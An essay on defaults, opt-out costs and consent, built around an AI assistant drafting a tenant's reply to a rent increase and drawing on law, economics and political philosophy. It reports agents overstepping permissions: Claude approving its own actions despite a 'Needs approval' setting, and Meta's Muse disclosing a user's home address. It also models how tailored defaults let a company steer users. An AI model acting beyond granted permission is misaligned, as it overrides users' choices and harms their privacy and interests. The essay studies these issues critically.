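Let *t* be the outcome a user would choose if changing the default were free, and *d* the default. Suppose that keeping the default loses the user (*t* − *d*)², so that being twice as far from what they want is four times as bad. Accepting costs *a*. Overriding costs *c* and gives the user exactly *t*. The user then keeps the default if

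(*t* − *d*)² ≤ *c* − *a*

A default-setter who knows *t* can therefore move the outcome by up to √(*c* − *a*) before the user objects.

For example, suppose a tenant grades letters from 0, which agrees to everything, to 10, which refuses and threatens legal action. The tenant would most like to send a 6, and would spend up to one minute to avoid a letter one point off and up to nine minutes to avoid one three points off. Accepting the draft takes 1 minute and overriding it takes 10, a difference of 9 minutes. The square root of 9 is 3, so the tenant will send any draft from 3 to 9. A company that wanted mild letters could draft a 3. If it added a "make it firmer" button that let the tenant override the draft in 2 minutes, it could move the letter by only one point.

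Because of the square root, a small added delay matters most where there was none before. Making overriding 15 seconds slower allows a move of half a point if accepting and overriding used to take the same time. If overriding already takes 9 minutes longer, another 15 seconds adds about 0.04 points.

A default has less influence when it is the same for everybody, because people want different things. If tenants' ideal letters are spread evenly from 0 to 10, a company that wants the mildest letters on average should draft a 0 for all of them. The 30 percent who want a 3 or less will send it, the rest will rewrite it, and the average letter will become 0.45 points milder. But if the assistant can tell from the conversation what each tenant wants, it can draft a letter three points milder than that, or a 0 for those who want a 3 or less. Every tenant will then send the draft, and the average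 letter will become 2.55 points milder. The knowledge an assistant uses to tailor letters to tenants can thus give the company more than five times as much influence.

The model assumes that users know what they want and can see how far the default is from it. A tenant who doesn't notice that the letter accepts the increase will leave that wording in, however easy it is to change. The model also represents the letter as one choice on one scale. A real draft settles many things, and a tenant may correct the first two and then run out of patience. The model holds *t* fixed, but some people who tried Bing as their default came to prefer it. It also assumes that overriding the default always gives users what they want, but in practice people also override good advice.

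### Who controls the way out

Someone other than the person who set the default may determine *c*. *Regulating Opt-Out* (Ayres, 2012) uses the term "altering rules" for the conditions that people must meet to replace a legal default. American sales law, for instance, gives buyers an implied warranty of merchantability, roughly a promise that goods are fit for ordinary use. A seller who wants to exclude it must mention merchantability by name or use a recognised formula such as "with all faults". A seller who uses other wording may fail to exclude the warranty.

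An altering rule is hard to meet if you don't know what it requires. Ayres describes asking repeatedly for very, very spicy food at a Thai restaurant, getting a moderately spicy dish, and failing to get the server to say which words would have worked. Courts also leave the required wording unspecified. In a well-known American building dispute, Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote only that the parties could have secured a different result by "apt and certain words". Ayres proposes that courts should normally supply wording that would have let the losing side win, so that later parties can use it.

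AI systems have altering rules too. OpenAI's Model Spec lets users change some defaults by implication and others only by explicit instruction. An assistant could follow Ayres's proposal by adding a line under the tenant's letter: "This accepts the increase. To contest it, reply 'contest'." That would make it easier for the tenant to notice that the letter takes a position and to have it redone.

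If a third party controls the opt-out process and dislikes the default, it can undo much of the default's effect. Willis (2013), in *When Nudges Fail*, calls a default "slippery" if it keeps fewer people than its makers intended, or only those who would have chosen it anyway. Her main example is overdrafts. American banks used to let customers overdraw their accounts with a debit card for a fee. In a 2006 sample, the median fee was $27 and the median overdraft by debit card was about $20. The 14 percent of customers who overdrew five or more times a year paid over 90 percent of all overdraft fees.

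In 2010 regulators changed the default so that banks could charge overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-off card payments only if the customer had agreed to overdraft coverage. The rule was mainly meant to protect people who overdrew often. The regulators cited research on automatic pension enrolment and expected most people to stay with the default. But at one large bank, frequent overdrafters were the most likely to leave it. Within months, 53 percent of customers who had been overdrawing ten or more times a year had agreed to coverage, compared with 21 percent of those who had overdrawn fewer than four times.

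The banks made it easy to leave the default and tiresome to stay with it. They sent out stamped reply cards, let customers agree by pressing a button on a cash machine, and posted staff beside the machines. Forms for new accounts required one tick to agree or decline, so doing nothing no longer selected either option. Some banks kept existing customers out of online banking until they answered. Customers who declined kept receiving offers, and in one survey almost half of those who had agreed said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing. In the model's terms, the banks lowered *c* and raised *a* until the default had little effect.

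Willis doubts that many customers simply wanted the coverage, because more than three quarters of people who had overdrawn in the past year said in a 2012 survey that they would rather have a card payment declined than pay a $35 fee. Over half of those who had paid a fee on a card payment or cash withdrawal did not believe they had ever agreed to coverage. Most customers did keep the default of no coverage. In one set of large banks, only 15 percent of all accounts had coverage by the end of 2010. But most customers never overdrew, so the default made little difference to them.

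Willis concludes that a protective default will not hold when a motivated firm opposes it, the firm has access to the customer, the choice is confusing and people are unsure what they want. AI products can easily meet all four conditions. Suppose an employer sets an assistant to ask before it sends any email. The employer has set the default, but the maker of the assistant designs the question. If the question appears for every email and has a large "always allow" button, many employees will soon press it and override the employer's default. Cookie banners often make refusing harder than accepting by putting "accept" on the first screen and "reject" in a settings menu, an imbalance that some laws try to prevent.

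### Bail in Kentucky and job centres in Poland

When decision-makers can be blamed for the result, a recommendation can change their decisions without telling them anything new. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, shows this with about 131,000 bail decisions that Kentucky judges made between 2011 and 2013. A court officer called the judge within a day of an arrest and described the case, and the judge decided in a few minutes whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. The officer could also report whether a simple points system rated the defendant's risk of being rearrested or missing court as low, moderate or high.

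In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The points system stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk." Even so, decisions not to require money rose by about 50 percent in the cases the recommendation covered.

Part of that rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels and now had to consider them. Albright estimates that judges were already using the levels in about 80 percent of cases, and that the recommendation by itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent among defendants near the cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points among people who faced minor charges and had none of the listed risk factors, even though their risk levels could have given judges hardly any new information.

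Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the criticism a judge would face for a mistake. Suppose a judge who releases someone without money bail receives 100 units of criticism if that person commits a crime or disappears. Requiring money has a 50 percent chance of keeping the person in jail, which the judge counts as 10 units of harm, so the expected harm is 5 units. The judge will then be lenient only if the chance of trouble is below 5 percent. If the judge can say that the law advised release, and this halves the criticism, the limit rises to 10 percent. Every defendant whose chance of trouble is between 5 and 10 percent now gets lenient bail, although the judge has learned nothing new about them.

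In this case the legislature gained authority by accepting some of the blame. It also chose how lenient to be, since the points system can rank defendants by risk but cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. Before the law, judges had been lenient in 32 percent of cases, and the new system recommended leniency in 90 percent. According to Albright, the state could have matched existing practice by recommending leniency only for scores below 4 on the 24-point scale. It set the cut-off at 14.

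Blame can also push judges towards detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that judges who are about to face a competitive election become much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then return to normal soon after the vote. The rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often apparently did more to protect judges from blame than to protect the public.

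These results do not show that recommendations control courts. An American Constitution Society brief (2018) on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia found that risk tools had little or no effect on how many people the states locked up. Both findings can be true if, for example, many of the defendants spared money bail would have paid it and been released anyway. The brief also reports very large differences in how closely individual judges followed the tools. A judge with a safe seat and firm views presumably finds it easier to override a recommendation than a nervous colleague does.

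In Kentucky the judge could override the recommendation, but the defendant, who had to live with the result, could not. Polish job centres had a similar arrangement. GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, describes how they used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into profiles that determined what help each person could apply for. The software calculated a score partly from a computer-based interview. HIIG, a German institute for internet research, notes that the interview questions sounded open but had fixed answers. The question about a person's main obstacle to returning to work allowed 22 answers. The software put 2 percent of people in the first profile, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third.

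Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska write in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling excluded large numbers of unemployed people from employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. For someone in the wrong profile, the cost of overriding was therefore close to infinite, which removes the model's limit on how far the setter can go. The clerk might still have been able to treat the profile as a starting point, but for the unemployed person it was somebody else's decision. When an institution says that a human can always override its system, this may be true of its staff but not of the people the system classifies.

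### Approving an action or vetoing it

An assistant that has drafted a letter accepting a rent increase can wait for the tenant's approval, or it can announce that it will send the letter at six o'clock unless the tenant objects. A tenant who reads the message and has a firm view gets the same result either way. The arrangements differ for tenants who don't respond because they are travelling, missed the message or couldn't face it. For them, the letter stays unsent if the assistant needs approval, but goes out and accepts the increase if they only have a veto.

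If 20 in every 100 tenants do not respond, switching from approval to veto changes the outcome for 20 letters, even though every tenant keeps the right to decide. An unwanted acceptance may matter little if the rent increase would take effect anyway when the tenant says nothing, but it costs the tenant money if silence would have left the old rent in place.

Requiring approval interrupts people for every action, even the harmless ones. Ayres's work on altering rules includes a model of confirmation windows, the boxes where users must confirm that they want to proceed. The extra step is worthwhile if it prevents more harm from mistakes than it causes by taking up people's time and discouraging any of them from doing what they wanted.

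Suppose 1,000 people delete a file, 50 of them by accident, and each lost file takes half an hour to replace. A confirmation box takes each person two seconds, or about 33 minutes in all. If it stops 20 of the 50 accidental deletions, it saves 10 hours. But Ayres observes that people get used to such boxes and confirm by reflex. Once the box stops only one accidental deletion, it saves 30 minutes but takes 33. Users seem to have become similarly used to Claude Code's permission prompts, since they approved more than 90 percent of them.

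A veto avoids this habit because people act only on exceptions, but they need either enough time to notice the action before it happens or a way to undo it afterwards. Ayres criticizes Windows for asking for confirmation before moving a file to the Recycle Bin, where the user could still recover it, but not before saving changes over an earlier version, which was then lost. An assistant could reasonably book a repair visit subject to a veto, since the tenant can cancel it. Accepting a new rent in writing is rare, matters a great deal and is hard to take back, so the assistant should wait for the tenant's approval.

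### Making people give reasons

Friction can also help users if it makes them think. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested "cognitive forcing functions", such as making people wait before they saw the AI's contribution. According to a summary by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people followed fewer of the AI's mistakes but also less of its good advice. They performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company competing for users has little reason to adopt them.

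*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) describes a classroom experiment that avoided the loss of good advice. Students at an American university each wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and an AI gave each student eight suggestions for improving it. Four were sound. The other four had deliberate flaws: an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, a faulty inference and an unsuitable structure. All students saw a note that AI content can include mistakes. One group of 65 accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, and another group of 64 also had to write a brief reason for every decision.

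The students who only clicked accepted 65 percent of the flawed suggestions, while those who gave reasons accepted 41 percent. The first group accepted 81 percent of the sound suggestions and the second accepted 86 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Having to give reasons therefore made students more likely to reject flawed suggestions but not sound ones.

Requiring separate clicks made little difference by itself. In a third group, students could accept all eight suggestions at once, and 32 percent did, compared with 31 percent of those who had to click eight times. In terms of the model, rejecting a suggestion took no more clicks than accepting it, but it took more thought, since a student could accept without reading but had to find a fault to reject. Asking for a reason either way makes accepting take some thought too, which narrows the gap.

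Kentucky's rule was one-sided by comparison, because judges needed a reason only when they departed from the recommendation. An assistant that asks the tenant "Why do you want to change this?" likewise discourages changes to its draft. Asking "Why does this letter suit you?" instead makes the tenant examine the draft.

Many of the students' reasons were superficial. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding" and "it's reasonable", and some wrote "Not really necessary" against every flawed suggestion. Only 14 of the students who rejected the invented theory mentioned that it might be false. Others rejected it because it did not support their argument, which would have been a poor reason to reject a true theory. About 16 percent of the students who had to give reasons still accepted everything. Tao and colleagues suspect that the requirement mostly helps students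 who already know the subject, which could widen the gap between them and the rest. Similarly, a tenant who knows nothing about rents can give "sounds professional" as a reason and be no better protected than before.

The experiment cannot show whether the benefit came from writing the reasons, from the extra time, or from the hint that some suggestions deserved doubt. It took place in one course, and the work was ungraded.

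### When overriding makes things worse

One objection to this friction is that it wastes time. Among the students who did not simply accept everything, those who gave reasons took a median of 297 seconds over their eight decisions, against 121 seconds for those who only clicked, or about 22 seconds more per suggestion. Half the suggestions were flawed, so the requirement prevented one flawed adoption for roughly every three minutes of extra work. If only 5 percent were flawed, which might be more realistic for a good assistant, and the requirement worked equally well, preventing one would take about half an hour. That would be far too long to spend on a comma error, but worthwhile for a mistake in a letter that commits someone to a year of higher rent.

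A more serious objection is that people often override an AI that is right. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with help from a multi-modal AI, which combined photographs and technical details. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI agreed with a panel of experts 75 percent of the time. Participants were right in 62 to 67 percent of cases, depending on what the AI showed them, so they would have done better by accepting all of its judgments.

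Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8 percent of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7 percent, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to fix one. They could somewhat tell the two apart, since they overrode 39 percent of the wrong advice and only 28 percent of the correct advice. But with two possible answers, overriding helps on average only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases, and here it was wrong in about a third of them.

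Experienced officials do not necessarily do better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied performed worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Making overrides harder for all judges would prevent many of these errors, but it would also discourage overrides by the remaining 10 percent, who at least matched the algorithm and may have had information that it lacked.

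Designers shouldn't discourage overrides just because the AI is usually right. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants what the AI concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. When the two conclusions agreed, people followed correct advice more often, 80 percent of the time instead of 71, but they also caught fewer of the AI's mistakes, 25 percent instead of 38. Agreement wasn't evidence that the AI was right, because the researchers had kept its accuracy at 75 percent in both cases. People's results improved only because they deferred more to an AI that was more accurate than they were. With a less accurate AI, the same display would have made their results worse.

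The experiment also had a correct answer for every car, which three experts had settled in advance. Some of the questions in a rent letter have correct answers too. Whether the notice is valid depends on the law, and a tenant who overrules a good assistant on this will probably make things worse. But whether to stay in the flat, and how much trouble with the landlord to accept for a lower rent, depend on what the tenant wants. An assistant can guess at that, but experts couldn't settle the correct answer in advance.

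## Does silence or a click count as consent?

If the tenant protests that they never agreed to the higher rent, the landlord can answer that they agreed by pressing send or by letting the assistant send the letter by itself. Political philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century over whether people consent to a government in a similar way, because most people have never explicitly agreed to the one they live under.

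### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

John Locke, in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), held that only a person's own consent can put them under a government. Since few people consent in words, he counted owning land in a country, lodging there for a week or even "barely travelling freely on the highway" as tacit consent to obey its laws. Unlike express consent, tacit consent lasts only as long as the person has the use of the land or road, and it does not make them a member of the society. Terms of service rest on much the same idea when they treat using a product as agreeing to them.

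David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), replied that consent of this kind is possible only where "a man imagines, that the matter depends on his choice". Most people think they owe allegiance by birth, so they do not express a choice by staying. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on daily wages is also not free to leave. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who does not consent to the captain's rule by staying on board when the alternative is to jump into the ocean and drown.

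The passenger complains that he never knew he was choosing and that he cannot get away. AI defaults justify the first complaint more often than the second. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions, some users presumably started working in it without noticing the change, but they could switch it off.

Hume thought the truest tacit consent came from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. The closest equivalent here is a tenant who learns how the assistant handles letters before connecting it to their mailbox.

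### When silence counts

In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons defines consent as knowingly and voluntarily giving someone else a right to act where normally only the person consenting is free to act. A person can do this without speaking. In Simmons's example, a chairman tells the board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of Thursday, and asks for objections. The members consent by saying nothing.

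Simmons gives five conditions for taking silence this way:

1. It is clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person is aware of this.
2. There is a definite and reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. The means of objecting are "reasonable and reasonably easily performed".
5. Objecting would not be "extremely detrimental" to the person.

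The first three conditions exclude silence that comes from a misunderstanding. The fourth fails if objecting is too difficult, for example if board members had to do a back handspring to object. The fifth fails if the consequences of objecting are too severe, for example if the chairman had objectors imprisoned. But a member who keeps quiet because they are nervous, or afraid of losing a lift to the station, has still consented. By this standard, very few people have tacitly consented to their government, because no government has asked them whether they consent. Even a formal offer to let them emigrate might fail the fifth condition, because leaving can mean losing home, family and friends.

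Because Simmons tolerates small obstacles to dissent, a company can use defaults to influence people's choices a fair amount without breaching any of his five conditions. In the earlier calculation, a company could move a tenant's letter three points towards mildness by making the draft take nine minutes longer to override than to accept. Nine extra minutes is a much smaller obstacle than a back handspring, so by Simmons's conditions a tenant who knowingly puts up with the milder letter has consented to it.

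Consent also doesn't show who made the decision. The chairman picked Tuesday at eight, and the members only allowed it. Similarly, a tenant who consents to the assistant's letter can no longer complain that nobody asked them, but the assistant may still have chosen the answer.

Simmons also separates consent from approval. A citizen may admire a government without ever having consented to it, and an outlaw who despises it may once have consented. By the same reasoning, a tenant who knowingly sends a letter has consented to it even if they resent every word, but a tenant who never saw the letter has not, even if they are delighted with it.

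### Three ways of sending the letter

A letter drafted by a tenant's AI assistant to accept a rent increase can go out in three ways. The tenant can press send. The assistant can show the draft and send it after ten minutes unless the tenant stops it. Or the tenant may have accepted, months ago, a setting that lets the assistant answer all letters, so the acceptance goes out without the tenant seeing it.

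| Simmons's condition | The tenant presses send | The assistant sends after ten minutes | The assistant relies on the old setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aware that consent is at issue | Only if they know that the letter accepts the increase | Only if they see the message and know what the letter does | Not for this letter |
| Reasonable time and a known way to object | Yes | A known way, but too little time | No time at all |
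| Clear end to that time | Yes, the click | Yes, the countdown | No |
| Objecting is easy | Yes | Yes, one tap | Depends on how hard the setting is to find |
| Objecting is not disastrous | Usually | Usually | Usually |

A click is an action, so the conditions under which silence counts as consent do not strictly apply to it. But Simmons requires all consent to be knowing, and a tenant may click to send a reply without knowing that it settles the rent. Labelling the button "Accept £950 a month" instead of "Send" would easily fix this.

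The countdown does not distinguish a tenant who read the draft and agreed from one who never saw it. Ten minutes is also too short to find the lease and look up local rents. The company could start the countdown only when the tenant opens the message, and allow several days if the notice gives the tenant that long to respond. If the tenant never opens the message, the assistant should not send the letter.

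Even with a longer countdown, the assistant needs some earlier agreement that the tenant's silence will mean yes. A chairman normally has the job of proposing meeting times, and board members know what silence means when he asks for objections. But a stranger cannot create an obligation by announcing that anyone who fails to object within ten minutes owes him money. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) notes that in general contract law, too, mere silence does not indicate a person's will. Simmons allows for an earlier agreement, since his conditions need not hold if the person confirms that they mean their silence as consent. A tenant who has told the assistant "if you hear nothing from me, send it" has mostly given that confirmation.

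The tenant's silence this month clearly isn't consent, because the tenant didn't know there was anything to object to. The tenant's earlier acceptance of the old setting is stronger evidence of consent, since it was an express act and possibly a deliberate delegation. But it counts only if it covered rent. The company could have the setting exclude anything that changes what the tenant pays, or show the tenant such letters first.

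Users also need a way to withdraw permission. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, could not revoke access to a folder from within the app once they had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones kept it. The only permanent ways it found to revoke access were through the operating system, where that was possible, or by uninstalling the app. Of the 21 research proposals the paper also reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

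A click is not inherently better consent than silence. The political theorist Ben Saunders argues this about organ donation in *Opt-out, mandated choice and informed consent* (2023). Some critics of opt-out systems would rather require everyone to choose, because they doubt that people who stay silent are informed. Saunders replies that people who must tick a box may be just as uninformed, as they often are when they accept cookie policies and software licences without reading them. Silence can also be informed if a government writes to everyone to explain the choice.

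Scholars disagree about whether that silence is then consent. Saunders (2012), in *Opt-out organ donation without presumptions*, argues that it is, given suitable background conditions. MacKay (2015), in *Opt-out and consent*, argues that opt-out policies do not secure people's actual consent. Saunders's conditions can also fail in practice. England switched to an opt-out system in May 2020, and other scholars have argued that the coronavirus pandemic kept the public from noticing. The tenant's silence during a countdown on a clearly explained letter may be better evidence of consent than a click on an unexplained one.

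### Consent to the product, the method and the letter

The tenant may have consented to three separate things: using the assistant, how it generally works, and the content of this letter. Agreeing to the terms of service covers only the first. It doesn't establish whether the assistant should ask before sending, and even a tenant who has chosen how the assistant works hasn't agreed to the letter's figure of £950 a month.

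Products can blur the line between the first two. The Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Michael and Roesner chose "Needs approval", but Claude sometimes approved its own actions anyway. In one test it created an email draft without asking, and when they asked why, it answered that it had inferred permission from their request. Users who have chosen to approve each action have good reason to think that nothing will happen until they approve it, so their silence cannot count as consent, even if a draft does little harm and the request perhaps implied it.

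Permission to do a job does not cover everything an agent does along the way. Michael and Roesner cite a Guardian report from September 2026 that Meta's agent Muse gave out a user's home address without permission, sending a buyer to his house. Someone who lets an agent deal with buyers has not obviously agreed to let it give out their home address.

Programmers face the same problem daily. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permissions they give AI agents and surveyed another 115. They recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent may do from what the user intended it to do. They also want users to be able to refuse a single action without ruling out the whole approach, or to rule out the approach altogether. For example, a tenant who stops a letter because of its tone may still accept the rent increase,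 while another may never want the agent to send an acceptance letter.

Even when an assistant asks for consent to every action, a person can approve each step without approving the combined result. Suppose the tenant has told the assistant that the landlord must not learn they are looking for another flat. They let it put three viewings in their calendar. A week later, they let it share the calendar with the landlord to find a time for a repair. Each request looks harmless, but the landlord can now see the viewings. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a display that describes what a pending action would lead to, given the earlier ones. People who used it approved fewer unsafe actions than people who saw the same evidence as a log, although the study was too small to be sure of the difference.

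Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. General rules that the users wrote in advance blocked less overreach than having them approve each action or leaving the review to an AI model. Yet a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Clicking yes to a particular action is the most specific consent a product can collect, and it evidently did not ensure that people understood what they were allowing.

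Consent to an agent's method also needs renewing. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) observes that people traditionally consent to one action and the consent ends when that action is done, whereas one request to an agent can set off a chain of further actions and involve other agents. If the tenant changes their mind halfway, another agent may carry on anyway.

### What the tenant would have agreed to

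A company might defend an unapproved letter by appealing to hypothetical consent, showing that the tenant would have accepted the increase if asked. Simmons says behaviour that reveals such a willingness only implies consent, because the person has not given anyone a right to act.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known objection in *The Original Position* (1973), where he wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a pale form of an actual one. Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday you discover that it is valuable. Nobody can fairly make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday because you would have accepted that price on Monday. Likewise, a tenant who would have accepted the rent increase last week may since have learned that the notice is invalid.

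Dworkin also argues that the fact that someone would have agreed often adds nothing to their reasons for agreeing. If the new rent is fair and moving would be expensive, those are reasons to accept, and the assistant can put them to the tenant. Predicting that the tenant would find them convincing doesn't make them stronger.

Yet hypothetical consent seems to matter in some cases. A doctor may give a transfusion to an unconscious patient who would want one. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, explains this by separating two reasons for asking people. One is to avoid treating them in ways that conflict with their deepest commitments. A good prediction can serve that purpose, so a doctor should care whether the unconscious patient is a Christian Scientist who would refuse the blood. The other reason is that some decisions belong to the person, whatever they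 would choose. If Enoch asks for the salt and his daughter withholds it for the sake of his health, she threatens none of his deep commitments but takes over a decision that is his. Predicting what he would choose cannot replace letting him decide.

The rent case is like the salt case because whether to pay more for a home is the tenant's decision, even if every prediction of that decision would be correct. Enoch mentions Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your borrowing it without asking. Many tenants would probably feel the same about a letter sent without asking them, even if they would have approved it.

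Predictions still have two proper uses. An assistant has to predict what the tenant would want in order to write a draft, and this takes no authority from a tenant who then reads it. An assistant can also act on a prediction when it cannot ask the tenant. A tenant who is in surgery and will lose the flat unless someone replies by midnight is in much the same position as the unconscious patient. Ordinarily, though, the company can reach the tenant and ask.

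### Accepting things unread

The argument so far may seem to require more attention than anyone has. People get on buses without reading the conditions of carriage, yet few would say they have agreed to nothing.

In *Consent by Residence* (2019), Stephen Puryear defends a version of Locke's view and argues that Simmons's standard for consent is too strict. He describes walking into a port terminal in Barbados past a sign stating that anyone who entered consented to a search. He argues that he consented to the search by entering, even though he only wanted to reach the city. On his view, people need not know every detail of what they consent to, as long as they could reasonably be expected to know that they are consenting and, in general terms, to what. Simmons later conceded that a man who orders a meal without realising he must pay still owes the money, unless his ignorance is excusable.

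On this standard, a tenant who has sent thirty of the assistant's letters about the boiler without trouble can send the next one unread and still consent to it. They know roughly what such letters contain, and checking every detail would take more time than it is worth. The tenant who sends the rent letter unread probably also consents to the higher rent in most cases. They pasted in a notice of a rent increase, so they could expect the reply to take some position on it, and they could have read the ten-line letter quickly.

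A tenant's approval of a drafted reply about rent would not count as consent if the draft also gave up the tenant's claim for a broken boiler in a polite closing phrase, because nobody would expect that in such a reply. Missing a term is also easier to excuse when reading would not have revealed it. A shop owner who approves several hundred lines of payment code can't be expected to find the line that rules out refunds.

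Even short, plain requests become hard to judge when there are too many, as with Claude Code's permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue. Puryear's test is what one can reasonably expect of a person, which depends on how much else the same product requires of them. A company whose agent sends a user 200 requests in a day has little basis for blaming them for not reading the 150th.

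## Does later endorsement make a default one's own choice?

Suppose an AI assistant relies on an old setting and sends a letter accepting a rent increase from £920 to £950 a month. The tenant finds the letter a week later and thinks it was the right answer. Simmons would say that the tenant approves of the decision but has not consented to it. Many people would still call the decision the tenant's own if the tenant stands by it after thinking it over. Philosophers call it endorsement when someone approves, on reflection, of a choice or of the motive or process behind it.

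A tenant can endorse one of these without the others. They may be happy to pay £950 and keep the flat, but dislike the timidity that made them avoid an argument, or resent that the assistant wrote to the landlord without asking. Theories of autonomy, or self-government, differ over how much each matters.

### Approving one's own motives

Much of the debate goes back to Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to do or not to do something, and a person's will is the desire that actually moves them to act. People also have second-order desires, which are desires about their desires. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug, to understand the patients better, without wanting to act on the craving. If someone wants a particular desire to move them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

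Frankfurt compares two addicts who always give in to their craving for a drug. One hates the addiction and wants the desire to abstain to win. The other is a "wanton", Frankfurt's term for someone who does not care which desire wins. A wanton may reason carefully about how to get the drug, but never considers whether to want it. Frankfurt thinks ordinary adults also act wantonly, some more often than others.

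Suppose three tenants send the assistant's acceptance of a £30-a-month rent increase because they dread a quarrel. The first wishes this fear did not control their life. The second has calculated exactly what the increase will cost but has never thought about the fear. The third likes being someone who values peace at home more than the money. On Frankfurt's account, only the third acts on a motive they want to act on.

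Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, who is delighted to be addicted. Course notes from Pomona College quote his verdict that this addict takes the drug "freely and of his own free will", even though he would have taken it regardless of what he wanted. By the same reasoning, a tenant who would have sent any draft could be acting of their own free will, provided they approve of the motive. But Frankfurt also writes that someone who lacks freedom of the will may feel that lack when they realise that the match between their will and their second-order volitions is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". The notes include the question of whether it matters how the match comes about. It seems to matter for the tenant, because the match is a matter of luck if the assistant happens to write what they approve of.

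Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who wrote about hypothetical contracts) applied a similar idea to autonomy in *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981). He argued that people are autonomous only if they identify with the influences that motivate them, and if the process of identifying with them meets certain constraints. One of these, quoted in Vice's *Personal Autonomy* (1999), excludes influences that make the process "in some way alien to the individual".

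Critics found the word "identify" ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that it can mean merely acknowledging a desire as part of oneself, which an addict can do with an addiction. It can also mean approving of the desire, but people disapprove of many traits that are plainly their own. If a tenant is ashamed of being stingy, the haggling letter they wrote is still theirs. Partly because of such objections, Dworkin revised the theory in 1988. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, the revised version requires only the capacity to ask whether one identifies with a desire. This is much easier to satisfy, since a tenant who sends a letter without thinking could still have asked themselves why they wanted to, and so may count as autonomous.

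Another objection is that the same influence can produce both a desire and a person's approval of it. Suppose a letting agency supplies an AI assistant that spends a year telling tenants that reasonable people don't argue about rent. A tenant may then want to avoid arguing and approve of that desire, with both attitudes coming from the agency. Asking whether the tenant also approves of the approval raises the same problem again, and there is no obvious point at which to stop asking.

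### Approving how the motive came about

John Christman's answer, published in 1991, was to look at a desire's history. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his conditions, which amount to the following. A person is autonomous in relation to a desire if:

1. they did not resist the way it developed when they attended to that process, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it
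2. nothing that inhibits self-reflection was influencing them when they failed to resist, or would have been
3. their self-reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Suppose the tenant watched a recording of how they came to want to accept. They pasted in the notice, saw one draft, read its friendly opening and began to feel that agreeing was the normal thing to do. They meet the first condition if they shrug and say they only wanted someone to find the words, but not if they say they would have stopped to ask for the other version. Bhat and colleagues came close to this test when they replayed writing sessions to the writers.

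The second condition excludes a tenant who is too exhausted to reflect. The third excludes one who decides that the flat is worth £950 because they are afraid to look up other rents. Together, the conditions explain what is wrong with the agency's year of messages better than Frankfurt's theory does. The tenant approves of their meekness, but would probably have resisted the messages if they had noticed what the agency was doing.

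Christman acknowledged that the hypothetical part of the test causes trouble, since accidental factors could affect what a person would have done. Whether a tenant objects to the recording, for example, might depend on their mood that day. He also noted that people can value a trait but hate how they acquired it, as someone might love playing the piano but hate how they learned. Similarly, a tenant might resent a budgeting app's scolding and still regard the resulting thrift as their own. Mele reports that Christman agreed, in correspondence, to require present rationality too, so a desire formed sensibly years ago doesn't qualify if the person now holds on to it irrationally. In a 2009 version of the test, Christman asks whether the person would feel alienated from the trait, unable to fit it into an acceptable story of their life. That version handles the piano case better, but something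 as minor as a letter about rent is rarely part of a person's life story.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein use people's own approval as a standard of welfare rather than autonomy. They say that the aim of many nudges is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, adds that the standard is meant to restrict what paternalists may do, not to answer the charge of paternalism, which he and Thaler accept.

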